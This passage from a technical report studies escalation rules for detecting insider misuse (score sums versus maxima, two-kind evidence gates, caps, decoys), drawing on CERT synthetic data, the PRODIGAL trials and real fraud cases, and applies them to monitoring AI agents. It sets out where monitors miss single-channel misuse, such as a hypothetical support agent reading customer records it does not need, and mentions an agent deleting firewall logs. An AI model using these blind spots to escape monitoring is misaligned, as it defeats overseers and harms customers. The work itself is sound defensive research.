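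The reason is visible in the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable a set of scores is under misuse than in a clean week. No other way of combining the scores catches more misuse for the same number of false alarms, provided that the assumptions about misuse are right. Suppose a clean agent's scores, x₁ to xₙ, are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If misuse raises every channel by the same small amount δ, the ratio is

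L = exp(δ × Σxᵢ − n × δ² / 2)

where exp means e raised to the power in brackets. The scores enter only through their sum, so the best rule is a limit on the sum. If misuse instead raises a single channel by μ, and nobody knows in advance which one, the ratio is an average over the possibilities:

L = (1/n) × Σ exp(μ × xᵢ − μ² / 2)

The exponential magnifies large scores so much that the largest one usually determines L. With five channels and a μ of 4, L is about 600 if one score is 4 and the rest are 0, which is strong evidence of misuse. If all five scores are 0.8, L is about 0.008, which is strong evidence against this kind of misuse. Both sets of scores add up to 4, so their sum does not distinguish them.

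The next table compares the two rules with limits set so that each flags 1% of clean agents. The limit is 5.2 for the sum and about 2.9 for the maximum.

| Average effect of the misuse | Caught by the sum | Caught by the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Raises one channel by 4 | 30% | 87% |
| Raises all five channels by 0.8 | 30% | 9% |
| Raises all five channels by 1.5 | 85% | 36% |

The sum does badly in the top row because it adds the ordinary variation of four irrelevant channels to the one that matters, so its limit has to be higher. The maximum does badly in the other rows because no single channel is unusual enough to exceed the limit.

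A reasonable objection to using a maximum is that a single extreme value can trip the rule, and backups, clean-ups and product launches give real activity logs more extreme values than a bell curve would predict. Extreme values can also trip a rule based on a sum, but its limit of 5.2 leaves more room for them than the maximum's limit of 2.9. A company that uses a maximum will need good baselines on each channel, such as separate ones for tickets and for clean-up work.

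The familiar escalation rules lie between the two. A rule that requires one signal from any channel takes the maximum. A count gate is a sum in which each kind of signal can contribute no more than one, so a strong signal of one kind cannot make up for the absence of others. Splunk's score threshold is a sum with no such limit unless the company adds a cap. It also avoids some of the noise in the table, because a detector that doesn't fire adds nothing to the score.

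Even so, a points system usually discards information before it adds up the points. The support agent's 1,286 reads on an ordinary day put it about 22 standard deviations above its baseline. If the detector fires above 3 standard deviations and always adds 10 points, those reads score the same as a day barely above 3. The company can avoid this by making the points depend on the size of the deviation.

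## Testing escalation rules on simulated insiders

The recall figures for misuse on one, two or three channels were based on assumed error rates. Researchers mostly measure recall on CERT's synthetic logs of an invented company, where they know who every insider is.

### An invented company

Bertrand and colleagues tested their baselines on these data, as did Canale. The data began as part of DARPA's ADAMS project, and Glasser and Lindauer (2013) explain in *Bridging the Gap* how they generated them. They simulated the logs that monitoring software on every workstation in a large organisation would collect over 500 days. Each invented employee has friends, interests, a personality and a level of job satisfaction, and these affect one another. For instance, if an employee's friends lose their jobs, the employee becomes less satisfied and less punctual.

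Many researchers use release 4.2, which covers 1,000 employees and about 32.8 million events. Yuan and Wu count 7,323 of those events as misuse by 70 insiders. *Release 4, Dataset 2 Notes*, which accompanies the data, describes five activity logs.

| Log | What it records |
|---|---|
| Logon | Logons and logoffs, at the employee's own PC, a shared one or a colleague's |
| Device | Connecting and disconnecting a thumb drive |
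| File | Copying a file to a removable drive |
| Web | The address of each page visited, with keywords from its content |
| Email | Sender, recipients, size, number of attachments and keywords |

An employee who copies a file to a thumb drive leaves an entry in both the file log and the device log, so a rule that counts logs could count one act twice. The data include no log of a customer database, so if the support agent worked at this company, its extra reads would not be recorded.

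The table lists the five scripts that the simulated insiders follow, taken from the data's documentation. The last column is inferred from the scripts, not counted from log entries.

| Scenario | What the insider does | Logs that should hold a trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1. WikiLeaks | Begins working after hours and using a thumb drive, uploads data to WikiLeaks, then leaves | Logon, device, web |
| 2. Job hunter | Visits job websites, approaches a competitor, and steals data on a thumb drive before leaving | Web, device, file, perhaps email |
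| 3. Keylogger | A disgruntled administrator puts a keylogger (software that records typing) on a supervisor's PC, then logs in as the supervisor and sends an alarming mass email | Web, device, file, logon, email |
| 4. Colleague's PC | Logs in to another user's machine, looks for interesting files and emails them home, more and more often over three months | Logon, email |
| 5. Dropbox | Uploads documents to Dropbox for personal gain after layoffs in the group | Web |

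Only the Dropbox insider misuses a single channel, and release 4.2 doesn't include that scenario. *Anomaly Detection for Scenario-based Insider Activities using CGAN Augmented Data* (Gayathri, Sajjanhar and colleagues, 2021) reports that the release's 70 insiders follow three scenarios, which match the first three in the table. Release 4.2 therefore tests an escalation rule only on insiders whose misuse should appear in at least three logs.

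Release 6.2 has all five scenarios, but only one insider for each among 4,000 employees. Yuan and Wu count four malicious actions by the Dropbox insider, all in one session, out of that employee's 42,438 actions, compared with 242 malicious actions in 53 sessions for the job hunter. Glasser and Lindauer also expect the Dropbox scenario to leave traces outside the web log, because the laid-off colleagues disappear from the staff directory and the insider becomes less punctual, but the support agent has no such history.

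### What invented logs can test

Glasser and Lindauer say they had no comparable real logs to copy, so they chose most of the settings for their data by "largely ad hoc" means. They add that they wrote each threat by hand, which kept the number of distinct threats small.

They explain the main limit with an example about thumb drives. The data can confirm that a detector finds the 0.1% of employees who use thumb drives most, but not that these employees are more likely to be insiders, because the people who wrote the scripts decided that. The release notes reflect the same decision by listing after-hours logons and unusual thumb-drive use as meaningful signs. A researcher can therefore learn how an escalation rule handles a given pattern of traces, but not how common that pattern is.

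Detectors can also overfit to the scripts. Gayathri and colleagues give their detector a count of each employee's visits to wikileaks.org. That should help with the first scenario, but it would not help if the insider uploaded the same files to another site.

The invented employees are also unusually easy to model. Each keeps the same average working hours from day to day, and Glasser and Lindauer found the data far cleaner than the real data ADAMS researchers eventually used. Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues later inserted fictional misuse into the logs of real users in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*. This makes the innocent activity realistic, though the misuse still follows a script.

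None of the insiders in the CERT data is an AI agent. Glasser and Lindauer wrote in 2013 that insider threats concern "the actions of humans and not machines", which was a reasonable assumption at the time.

### A gate that needs two kinds of evidence

Kausar and colleagues, whose formula for baselines appeared earlier, come closest to a direct test of a multi-signal threshold. In the September 2026 version of their paper, the SIEM gives each employee a risk score. It issues an early alert for triage at a low score and a confirmed alert, their term for an escalation, only when three conditions hold:

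- the score exceeds the employee's limit
- at least two kinds of evidence are present
- the evidence has a combined weight of at least 2.5

The software recognises eight kinds of evidence. Four concern data and how it moves: exporting or gathering files, using an unapproved destination, a chain of steps that resembles data theft, and a "stealth pattern". The others are unauthorised after-hours activity, a burst of email, phishing-like email, and signs of bad intent inferred from behaviour. The gate counts kinds of evidence rather than log systems, so an export to an unapproved destination might satisfy it even if both facts came from one log.

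The limit varies from one employee to another:

limit = 4.0 + role adjustment + 1.2 × (trust − 0.5)

Trust starts at 0.70, falls by 0.18 when an alert about the employee proves correct, and rises by 0.05 after a false alarm. The role adjustment is 0 for ordinary staff, 0.8 for analysts and 1.2 for administrators, so an ordinary employee starts with a limit of 4.24 and an administrator with 5.44. The higher limit makes administrators harder to flag, while Splunk's example of multiplying their points by 1.5 makes them easier to flag. A higher limit is reasonable because administrators do more things that look odd, but extra points are also reasonable because administrators can do more damage. A company would have to decide which argument matters more for an agent that can open every customer's record.

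The support agent shows what the second condition adds. Its 1,286 reads are about 22 standard deviations above its baseline, but the software caps the deviation at 6. Kausar and colleagues give such deviations a weight of 0.9, so the agent scores 5.4 points, which is above the limit for an ordinary employee and just below the limit for an administrator. But a deviation from baseline isn't one of the eight kinds of evidence. Unless the reads also matched one of those, the gate would stay closed and the case would never get past an early alert, however long the reads continued.

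### What the gate gained and lost in simulation

The researchers tested four versions of the system in a simulated organisation with 42 employees, eight of whom were insiders. They ran each version ten times, with 240 time steps per run. They call the simulated employees "agents", as is usual in this type of simulation, but they are simple programs that stand in for people.

| Version | Insiders caught | False confirmed alerts per run | Mean steps to a confirmed alert |
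|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rules and baselines | 95.0% | 33.7 | 20.5 |
| With inferred intent and email evidence | 100% | 49.3 | 15.7 |
| With the gate and its companion filters as well | 83.8% | 0.2 | 53.0 |
| With an added email model trained on messages from Enron | 90.0% | 0.0 | 82.8 |

The gate and its filters removed nearly all the false alerts, but the system then missed 13 of the 80 insiders across the ten runs. It also took more than three times as long to confirm the ones it caught. Kausar and colleagues regard the delay as a deliberate tradeoff and advise companies to block high-risk actions or ask for extra proof of identity without waiting for confirmation.

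The size of the delay is uncertain. In the January version of the paper, the gated system took an average of 15.2 steps, about the same as the ungated one, and caught 87.5% of insiders. The ungated system's results barely changed between versions. How much a gate impairs detection seems to depend heavily on how the designers set it up, so these figures may not apply elsewhere. The times for the Enron version also need caution, because its longest delays average 256 steps, more than the stated length of a run.

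Insiders make up 19% of this organisation, which inflates every version's precision. Over ten runs, the gated system wrongly confirmed innocent employees twice in 340 chances, or about 0.6% of the time. If only 0.5% of employees were insiders, its precision would fall from 97% in the simulation to roughly 42%. The precision of the ungated system with the same evidence would fall from 63% to about 4%. These estimates rest on only two false alarms, but they suggest that the gate would help even more where misuse is rare.

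The gate's own contribution is less clear. The same version also compares exports with those of peers, suppresses routine and scheduled activity, and discounts suspicious evidence when approved work could explain it. Any of these could have removed false alerts or an alert about a real insider. Kausar and colleagues don't report a version that adds only the two-kind requirement, so readers can't separate its effect from that of the filters.

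Their tests of the email model show how much a gate can depend on one source of evidence. With the email component switched off, the Enron version caught no insiders. The trained model alone caught 60%, and adding a keyword list raised this to 90%. This set-up uses email as its primary evidence, so it would presumably miss an agent without a mailbox.

A poor detector can also make a gate too easy to pass. The researchers tried the Enron-trained classifier on invented workplace email from a different setting. It flagged nothing at the cutoff that had worked best on Enron's messages and everything at the much lower cutoff used in the simulation. If one kind of evidence is always present, a gate that requires two kinds needs only one more. The support agent's case might then pass, but only because the email detector flagged every message.

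### The 13 missed insiders

Kausar and colleagues then tested the approach on release 4.2 of the CERT data, which they call a "real enterprise insider-threat dataset". Glasser and Lindauer's account makes clear that the data is simulated. The test therefore shows how the system handles logs that someone else generated, with different insiders, but not how it would perform in a working company.

The researchers used 76,622 employee-days, including all 966 malicious ones. Bertrand and colleagues count 330,452 employee-days in the full release, so the malicious share rose from 0.3% to 1.3% in the subset. The employee counts below follow from the recall and precision that Kausar and colleagues report.

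| Version | Insiders caught, out of 70 | Innocent employees flagged | False positives per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated rules | 70 | 145 | 79.7 |
| Isolation forest, a general outlier detector | 63 | 74 | 15.1 |
| Gated system, all evidence | 57 | 42 | 6.3 |
| Gated system without email evidence | 57 | 43 | 6.3 |
| Gated system with email evidence only | 42 | 56 | 0.7 |

The gated system missed 13 of the 70 insiders (a recall of 0.814), but it also removed 103 innocent employees from the investigators' list. Many companies would accept that tradeoff, though the 13 might include the insiders who were most important to catch.

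The ungated rules' perfect recall is a poor measure of how many insiders are missed because of the gate. If the daily average covers all 502 days, these rules produced about 40,000 false positives, more than half of the harmless employee-days in the test. Rules that fire so often will catch most insiders whatever they do, and no company could use them as they stand. The isolation forest, which has no gate, missed seven insiders with about 15 false positives a day. That comparison suggests a smaller loss from the gate, but the two methods differ in much more than the gate.

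Release 4.2 was designed without single-channel cases, so they cannot explain the 13 missed insiders. Some of the 13 may have left only faint traces in all but one log, or the peer comparison and other filters may have removed them. Kausar and colleagues give no results by scenario in the paper or its appendix. They have published their code, so another team could work out which insiders the system missed and what evidence it had on each.

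The drop from 100% to 81% is between the losses that the k-of-n calculation predicted for misuse on two channels and on three, and much smaller than the predicted drop from 82% to 6% for misuse on one. This is what one would expect from data without single-channel insiders, although the calculation assumed different detectors and a different false-alarm rate.

A single recall figure can also hide a group of cases that the rule almost never catches. Suppose a test has 65 insiders who misuse three channels and five who misuse one. With the recall figures from the earlier calculation, a two-signal rule would catch 90% of the first group and 6% of the second, for an overall recall of 84%. At a company where half the cases were single-channel, the same rule's recall would be 48%.

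Kausar and colleagues come closest to a breakdown by channel in their email results. The system caught 42 insiders with email evidence alone. The full system caught 57, and still caught 57 when email evidence was removed, so the other evidence was evidently enough. The email-only result also implies either that the email log contained two kinds of evidence that the gate could count, or that the researchers relaxed the gate for that test. If the log did contain two kinds, a two-kind gate can escalate some single-channel misuse, provided that the designers have defined enough kinds of evidence for that channel.

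An escalation rule can also require corroboration by waiting for the same signal to repeat. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) analyses decoys, which are fake resources that nobody should need to open. In its two-stage model, the software reports an insider only after two interactions with the same decoy. If innocent employees never return to a decoy, they cause no false alarms, but a malicious insider who never returns also goes undetected. This rule would suit the support agent better than one that requires a second kind of evidence. An agent that opens thousands of records a week could well open the same fake customer's record twice, and both reads would be in the database log.

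### Which logs reveal which insiders

An older study, *ADSAGE* (Garchery and Granitzer, 2020), does break its results down by scenario and by log. It used release 6.2 and gave each detector only one log, either logons, email or web browsing. The study's own method, also called ADSAGE, treats each event as a link between two things, such as a user and a computer, and learns which links are plausible for that user. The study compared it with other detectors, including simple rules such as flagging any website that an employee hasn't visited before.

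Every day, each detector ranked all 4,000 employees by suspicion. The researchers calculated the share of malicious employees (the recall) that a team would find if it investigated the top 10, the top 100 and so on, up to all 4,000. The scores below are the average recall across this range. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. Each score is for the best of the four or five detectors that the researchers tried on that log.

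| Scenario | Logon log | Email log | Web log |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Job hunter | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Keylogger | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Colleague's PC | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Dropbox | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Garchery and Granitzer say the job hunter's misuse involves no logon activity, yet the best logon detector scored 0.67. A score that high can therefore arise by chance, especially when it is the best of several.

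By that standard, the email detectors missed the keylogger insider even though he sent a mass email to cause panic, possibly because he sent it while logged in as his supervisor and the log would record it under the supervisor's name. Of the three logs, only the logon log clearly revealed him. A rule that required alerts from two of these three logs would probably have missed him, although his misuse should leave traces in all five logs in the data. Weak detectors, like missing logs, can make misuse that spans several channels appear in only one.

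The Dropbox insider, by contrast, seems to have been detectable on several channels. The misuse was on the web, where the rule for new websites scored a perfect 1.00, but the best logon and email detectors did nearly as well. If misuse on one channel usually showed up on the others, a multi-signal threshold would be much safer.

The two logon detectors that received the time of day and the day of the week as inputs scored only about 0.5, no better than chance, which suggests that the insider's declining punctuality does not explain the logon result. Two simple rules that looked only at which computer the employee used scored 0.96, almost as high as the best detector, which also used the time of each logon. This insider had just one malicious session, so an unrelated logon to an unusual machine on the same day could have produced the high scores, and it would be unwise to build a rule on them.

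These scores also average over investigation budgets that no company has. Garchery and Granitzer also scored ADSAGE on budgets of up to 400 employees a day, using a test period in which the only misuse was the job hunter and the colleague's-PC scenario. Across both, it scored 0.43 with the logon log and 0.45 with email. Monitoring more channels helped, as an earlier system by Tuor and colleagues that used every log scored 0.73.

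Garchery and Granitzer conclude that their detectors overlap only partly and suggest combining the scores. Partial overlap is a good reason to monitor more logs, but not to require suspicious activity in several of them before escalating.

### Newer tests and the missing agents

Newer detectors score better on the CERT data, but their results are hard to use for this question. Gayathri and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the three scenarios in release 4.2, after generating artificial examples of the rarer ones. They merged features from all the logs into one set, so their design can't show which log exposed which insider.

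*MambaITD* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines the order of an employee's actions with the time between them. It reports a recall of 90.8%, a precision of 91.8% and a false-positive rate of 7.9% on release 4.2, with all the insiders pooled. These figures are consistent only if about half the test cases were malicious. In the release itself, 0.3% of employee-days are malicious, so the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 3%. That many false alarms would create the kind of workload that leads companies to demand a second signal.

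None of these studies tests an escalation rule with AI agents as the insiders, though some involve AI in other roles. *Audit-LLM* (2024) uses a team of AI agents to look for human insiders in the CERT logs. *A novel deep synthesis based insider intrusion detection* (2025) deals with generative AI that creates fake user profiles and imitates legitimate behaviour. Canale's 39 bulk data movements, each visible in only one log, are a closer match for the support agent's misuse, but they came from simulated services.

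A company could run such a test itself, and in some ways agents are easier to test than employees. The company could give the support agent a copy of the customer database filled with invented people, let it answer tickets, and script extra reads into some sessions. It would then run the logs through its usual detectors and escalation rule. It wouldn't matter whether the agent realised that the customers were fake, because the company would be testing the rule and not the agent's character.

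For each planted case, the testers should record which detectors fired, which account each signal went to, whether the case escalated and how long that took. They should report recall separately for misuse on one channel, two channels and three. They should measure false alarms on the agent's real work, because a made-up week is likely to have fewer clean-ups, product launches and other unusual but innocent events.

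The test also needs enough planted cases to estimate recall precisely. If none of ten single-channel cases escalates, the rule's true recall for such cases could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If none of 50 escalates, the upper limit is about 6%. Software can repeat the same week 50 times, which employees can't, but the runs would need to vary in size, timing and type of record, since 50 copies of one script would mostly measure how the rule handles that script.

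## Comparing the rules with real cases of human insiders

A company that plants test cases has to decide how many should touch only one channel. Records of real insider cases could help, since they show whether single-channel misuse happens and how it is discovered.

### How fraud in financial firms came to light

*Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) used US Secret Service case files to examine 80 frauds, mostly against banks and other financial firms. Insiders committed 67 of them and outsiders committed 13. In the 47 insider cases with known dates, the employee had worked for the organisation for an average of more than five years before the fraud began. The fraud then went undetected for an average of almost 32 months.

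Most of these people did not need technical skill. In 57 of the 80 cases the fraudster used authorised access or found a non-technical way around a procedure, and only six fraudsters had technical jobs. Employees who made fraudulent wire transfers, for instance, used "merely the system that everyone used to complete that particular transaction". The frauds of the 14 customer service employees, whose jobs were most like the support agent's, lasted ten months on average, compared with 41 for accountants. Cummings and colleagues suggest that customer service work may be easier to audit.

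Software detected very few of these frauds. Of the roughly 44 cases with a known method of detection, audits exposed 41%, non-technical means such as customer complaints and suspicious colleagues exposed 39%, and fraud-monitoring software exposed 6% (two or three cases). None of the employees who detected a fraud worked in IT. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that software may have stopped other frauds before they did enough damage to attract the Secret Service's attention, so the 6% does not measure the software's recall. They add that some organisations may have collected useful logs but lacked the tools to correlate them.

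Logs were more useful for finding the culprit once someone had noticed a problem. Cummings and colleagues summarise an earlier study of 23 incidents in banking and finance, in which audit logs helped to identify 74% of the insiders. They could confirm that investigators had used transaction, database or access logs in only 20% of their own cases.

A much larger and newer collection of cases also shows how often detection depends on people speaking up. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), draws on 2,402 cases from 143 countries. A typical case lasted 12 months before detection, and 43% of cases came to light after a tip, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). More than half of the tips came from employees. Some of the frauds involved no computer misuse, so the figures describe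 workplace fraud in general.

### Insiders who mainly used one tool

Cummings and colleagues sorted their cases by job, method and duration, but their findings don't include the number of systems each insider used, so the share of cases involving only one system is unknown. Some of their anonymous case summaries are detailed enough to show which records the misuse probably touched.

One insider managed a branch of a national bank. His father had met an identity thief in prison, and the thief offered the manager $1,000 for each customer account he disclosed. The manager refused at first, but his father talked him into it. Over three months he looked up 25 named people and passed on their details by phone or on paper. The thief's team used the details to make fake identity documents and withdrew $228,000. After customers reported that someone had used their accounts, investigators traced the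 leak to the manager through the access logs for customer records.

The manager looked up the details and passed them on, but only the lookups left entries in a computer log. A count gate that required signals from two channels would therefore probably have missed him. A rule that needed only one signal might have missed him too, because 25 lookups in three months is about two a week, far too few to stand out in a branch manager's daily count. To find the improper lookups, the bank would have needed to check whether each lookup had a reason, as hospitals can do with patient records.

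Another insider processed loans at a bank and had full rights to read and change loan records. She had taken out two legitimate loans from her employer, worth $39,000 in total. She then used her access several times to increase the loan amounts and withdrew the difference, stealing about $112,000. A routine audit exposed her because her loan file was missing documents, which she had removed to hide the fraud. The withdrawals would have appeared in a second log, but they would have looked like a borrower's normal draws on her own loan.

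The 2004 report on the earlier banking study opens with a similar case. According to CU Times' *Greed most common reason for insider crimes in financial services* (2004), two credit union employees who were authorised to update credit reports began doing so for money in 1996. Fraud losses exceeded $215,000. Because updating credit reports was their job, the log entries for the corrupt updates may have looked much like those for honest ones.

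A software developer at a credit card company left evidence in many more places. Corporate accounts could not earn points in the company's rewards programme. He guessed a colleague's password, used the colleague's account to install a backdoor (a hidden way past the programme's checks), and linked his own accounts to several companies' cards. He collected about 46 million points and turned some of them into $300,000 by selling gift cards online. Internal fraud investigators caught him.

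The table compares these cases with one at a call centre, where employees printed customer records for an outsider and sometimes had new cards sent to addresses they could use. The middle column is inferred from the summaries in Cummings and colleagues, which do not list the logs each company kept.

| Insider | Logs that should hold a trace | What exposed the misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Branch manager | Customer records | Customers' reports, followed by a search of the access logs |
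| Loan processor | Loan records, plus ordinary-looking withdrawals | A routine audit |
| Call-centre employees | Customer records, printing, card orders | Not stated |
| Software developer | Logons, software changes, rewards accounts | Internal fraud investigators |

Multi-signal thresholds suit cases like the developer's, provided the company can link the evidence. He logged on in his colleague's name and sent the points to his own customer accounts. A SIEM that counted signals by account might have recorded only one signal on each account and escalated none of them.

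An attack that affects many machines may still appear in only one channel. The *Insider Threat Study* (2004), by the U.S. Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center, describes a logic bomb that deleted ten billion files at a financial services company in March 2002. It affected more than 1,300 servers, and repairs cost about $3 million. If deleted files had been the only evidence from each server, a gate that counted kinds of evidence would have counted just one across all the servers.

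### How stolen information left the company

CERT's *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011) also examined how insiders took intellectual property out of their organisations, using 50 thefts. Insiders used work email in 15 of them, removable media such as CDs and thumb drives in 15, remote access to the network in 14, and laptops in 10. They took printed documents in four and transferred files from inside the network by other means in three.

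These figures sum to 61 routes for 50 cases. If every case had at least one known route, at most 11 thieves used more than one. Of the thieves who used email, 47% also used another route, most often a laptop. Hanley and colleagues suggest that an analyst who suspects theft by email should check the other routes too. Under this advice, the analyst looks for a second route after the case has reached a person, whereas a multi-signal threshold requires one before the case reaches anyone.

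A thief who sends files out by only one route can still show up in two channels, because he has to open the files before sending them. But 44% of these insiders were engineers or scientists, who presumably opened technical files as part of their normal work. If one of them emailed files out, the company might have entries in both the file log and the mail log but get a signal only from the mail log.

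Istari's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* reports that a later edition of CERT's *Common Sense Guide*, based on 3,000 cases, lists email, removable media and paper as the most common routes for taking data out. Paper is a particular problem for a rule that counts signals because copying a name and account number by hand leaves no log entry, although printing may leave one.

### Planting insiders in a real company's logs

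The ADAMS project, which led to CERT's synthetic data, also tested detectors on real activity. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) described the first results. Monitoring software on the workstations of about 5,500 people at an unnamed company recorded logons, files, email, instant messages, printing, web browsing and running programs. Each person generated about 1,000 records a day.

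A red team led by CERT simulated insiders by adding invented records to real users' data. It based its scenarios on known cases and chose users whose normal activity fitted them. The researchers running the detectors received the answers only after they had produced their results. Their system, PRODIGAL, had three types of detector. Indicators covered one or two kinds of activity, anomaly detectors searched more widely for unusual combinations, and scenario detectors searched for the pattern of a particular crime.

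In September 2012 the red team added misuse to 98 user-days (a user-day is one person's activity on one day). In the main scenario, three colleagues stole intellectual property to start their own company. The table shows how some of the detectors ranked these 98 user-days among all the user-days that month. The second column gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random malicious user-day ranks above a random innocent one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

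| Detector | AUC | Malicious days in the top 500 | Malicious days in the top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best general anomaly detector | 0.97 | 3 | 72 |
| Scenario detector for a thief who recruits colleagues | 0.81 | 43 | 48 |
| File activity | 0.88 | 17 | 54 |
| File and web activity | 0.73 | 4 | 50 |
| File, web and logon activity | 0.53 | 3 | 8 |
| Web activity | 0.48 | 0 | 5 |

The general detector has the best AUC, but a team with time to review 500 user-days would find only three malicious ones with it, compared with 43 using the scenario detector. The scenario detector happened to suit the red team's main scenario, which its designers had not seen, but it excluded 33 of the malicious days because they did not fit its assumptions.

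The file detector did worse when the researchers added web activity, and worse again when they added logons. October's results were similar, with an AUC of 0.87 for files alone and 0.43 for all three. Senator and colleagues attribute the poor result for web activity to how little of it the scenarios contained. They do not explain how the mixed detectors weighed each kind of activity, so the table does not isolate the effect of adding a channel. Still, the earlier comparison of sums and maxima would lead us to expect this pattern when most of the evidence is on one channel and the others add noise.

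Misuse that left records in several channels could also stand out in just one. In October the red team planted two more groups of three colleagues starting a company. Both groups left records of file access, web browsing and running programs, and one also sent text messages. Young, Memory and colleagues report in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* that a surge in file activity over five consecutive days gave the conspirators away. The best detector ranked a day from one group 13th and a day from the other 17th out of about 150,000 user-days. Requiring a second signal could have delayed or prevented those discoveries, even though the misuse had also left records in other channels.

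### Whether combining detectors helped

The 2013 trial scored each detector separately. The researchers later combined their results into a single ranking, because an analyst can't work from dozens of lists. Goldberg, Young and colleagues tested the combination in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, using 16 months of data into which the red team had inserted 54 instances of 28 scenarios.

The method first pools the top 1% of user-days from every detector as a rough consensus. It starts with the detector that best matches this pool, then tries the others, beginning with those least like the ones already chosen. It averages in a new detector's scores only if the result matches the pool at least as well as before. The researchers also tried taking the highest score instead of the average, but do not report how well that worked.

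The combined ranking had an average AUC of 0.85. The best single detector in each month averaged between 0.88 and 0.89, but it changed from month to month, and the researchers could identify it only afterwards, using the red team's answers. One detector scored 0.97 in May 2013, when the combination scored 0.85, but over the whole period that detector averaged only 85% of the combination's AUC. A company that relied on it alone would usually have done worse than one that used the combination.

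Combining detectors therefore protected against choosing the wrong one. The combination usually did slightly worse than the month's best detector, which beat it in 13 of the 16 months. In November 2012, the file-activity detector was best, scoring 0.79 to the combination's 0.75. In February 2014, a detector that monitored only removable drives scored 0.98 and the combination 0.85, although Goldberg and colleagues question that detector's AUC because it scores only the days it identifies as unusual. The combination also left out the month's best detector in 12 of the 16 months.

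These results don't support a count gate, because PRODIGAL never required two channels to agree. It averaged scores and ranked every user-day, so one very high score could move a day up the list, though averaging would weaken its effect. Goldberg and colleagues also expected analysts to start with one highly ranked day and find the rest of the scheme themselves.

### What the case files leave out

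Like CERT's repository, these case collections cannot be used to calculate an escalation rule's miss rate, because they leave out insiders whom nobody caught. They also leave out many who were caught. In a 2010 survey that Hanley and colleagues cite, respondents said they had handled 72% of insider incidents internally, with no legal action or police involvement. Cummings and colleagues explain that companies may not pursue a case because the loss is small, they expect a light sentence or they fear bad publicity.

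Suppose 100 insiders misuse one channel, another 100 misuse two, and only the two-signal rule from the earlier worked case can catch them. It would catch six of the first group and 66 of the second. Single-channel misuse would make up 8% of the case files but half of the real misuse, so anyone who designed a rule from those files would think the problem was rare.

Audits, customers and colleagues exposed most of the financial frauds, so the case files are biased toward misuse that left something for a person to notice. These means of detection do not depend on how many channels the misuse touched, which may be why the files include people like the branch manager. His lookups were discovered only after the thief's team had taken customers' money. If he had read the same 25 records out of curiosity, no customer would have had a reason to complain.

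Hanley and colleagues introduced another bias by choosing only the 50 of 64 thefts that were likely to have left evidence that monitoring software could detect. This made sense for a study of technical evidence, but it excluded some of the thefts that are hardest to detect through monitoring.

The ADAMS trials avoid part of this problem because the red team knew about every insider it had planted. Goldberg and colleagues point out that they still could not measure true recall or false-alarm rates, because they did not know whether any of the company's real employees were misusing their access. They could measure only how well the detectors found the planted misuse. The red team also confined each case to a single month. Young and colleagues cite a CERT finding that two-thirds of known insider scenarios develop in less than a month, but the average financial fraud lasted almost 32 months,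 so the trials provide little evidence about frauds of that kind.

### From human cases to agents

Two features of the human cases, authorised access and ordinary tools, apply most directly to agents. The support agent reads records through the same connection it uses for its tickets, much as the loan processor changed her own loans in the system she used for everyone else's. A detector built to find hacking tools would be of little use against either.

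The long duration of the human cases does not carry over to AI agents. The support agent, reading 886 more records a day than its usual 400, opens as many extra records in about 40 minutes as the branch manager did in three months. That speed makes misuse easier to detect by volume, but it leaves less time to respond and gives auditors fewer chances to find it. A company that audits one randomly chosen week each year would have two or three chances to find a fraud that lasted 32 months. If the support agent misbehaved for only one week, the audit would have a 1 in 52 chance of choosing that week.

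Tips from colleagues are also mostly unavailable, because an agent has no coworkers to notice unusual hours or sudden wealth. Its owner may notice strange replies, and customers can complain if someone uses their data, but neither would notice an agent that only reads data it doesn't need. An agent's confession is also less useful than that of the branch manager, who admitted the scheme and helped investigators catch the outsider.

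It is harder for an agent than for a person to pass on stolen information without leaving a record. The branch manager could pass on account details in a phone call that left no computer record of what he said. An agent has to send information through software, so a company that logs all of the agent's tools should have a record of the transfer. This doesn't help in the support agent's case, because that agent reads the information but doesn't pass it on.

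The ADAMS results may also apply poorly to AI agents because the monitoring software ran on employees' workstations. A support agent that runs on a server and queries the database directly has no workstation, so workstation software would record none of its 9,000 reads.

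## Escalating on a single signal

A company can make up for the missing workstation logs by sending the customer database's log to its SIEM. The support agent's reads then produce a signal, and the company must decide when to send that signal to an investigator without waiting for a second one.

The simplest way to escalate on a single signal is to list events that always go to an investigator. If an agent switches off logging, changes its own permissions or copies the whole customer table, an investigator should see the case that day, whatever the other channels show. The patching agent that deleted the firewall logs would trigger such a rule, provided the SIEM received a record of the deletion before the logs disappeared. In Splunk, a company can set up such a rule by sending a detector's findings straight to the analysts' queue.

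A short list causes few false alarms, but somebody has to think of each event in advance. The support agent's misuse would not be on the list, because each of its 9,000 weekly reads looks ordinary.

### Caps and decoys

A hard cap is a fixed limit on volume, such as 800 reads a day. Unlike a baseline, it doesn't rise when misuse continues. If the support agent makes 1,286 reads a day at a steady pace, it reaches the cap after about 15 hours. If the database then refuses further reads until the next day, and the agent needs 400 reads for its tickets, it can open at most 400 records without cause that day.

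The cap causes problems on days with unusual but legitimate work. A product launch that brings 800 tickets uses up the whole allowance, and a clean-up of duplicate accounts needs more than four times that. Someone has to raise the cap for those days and remember to lower it afterwards. The company also needs a second cap for the whole group of agents, because twenty copies could open 8,000 records without cause in a day while each stayed within its own cap.

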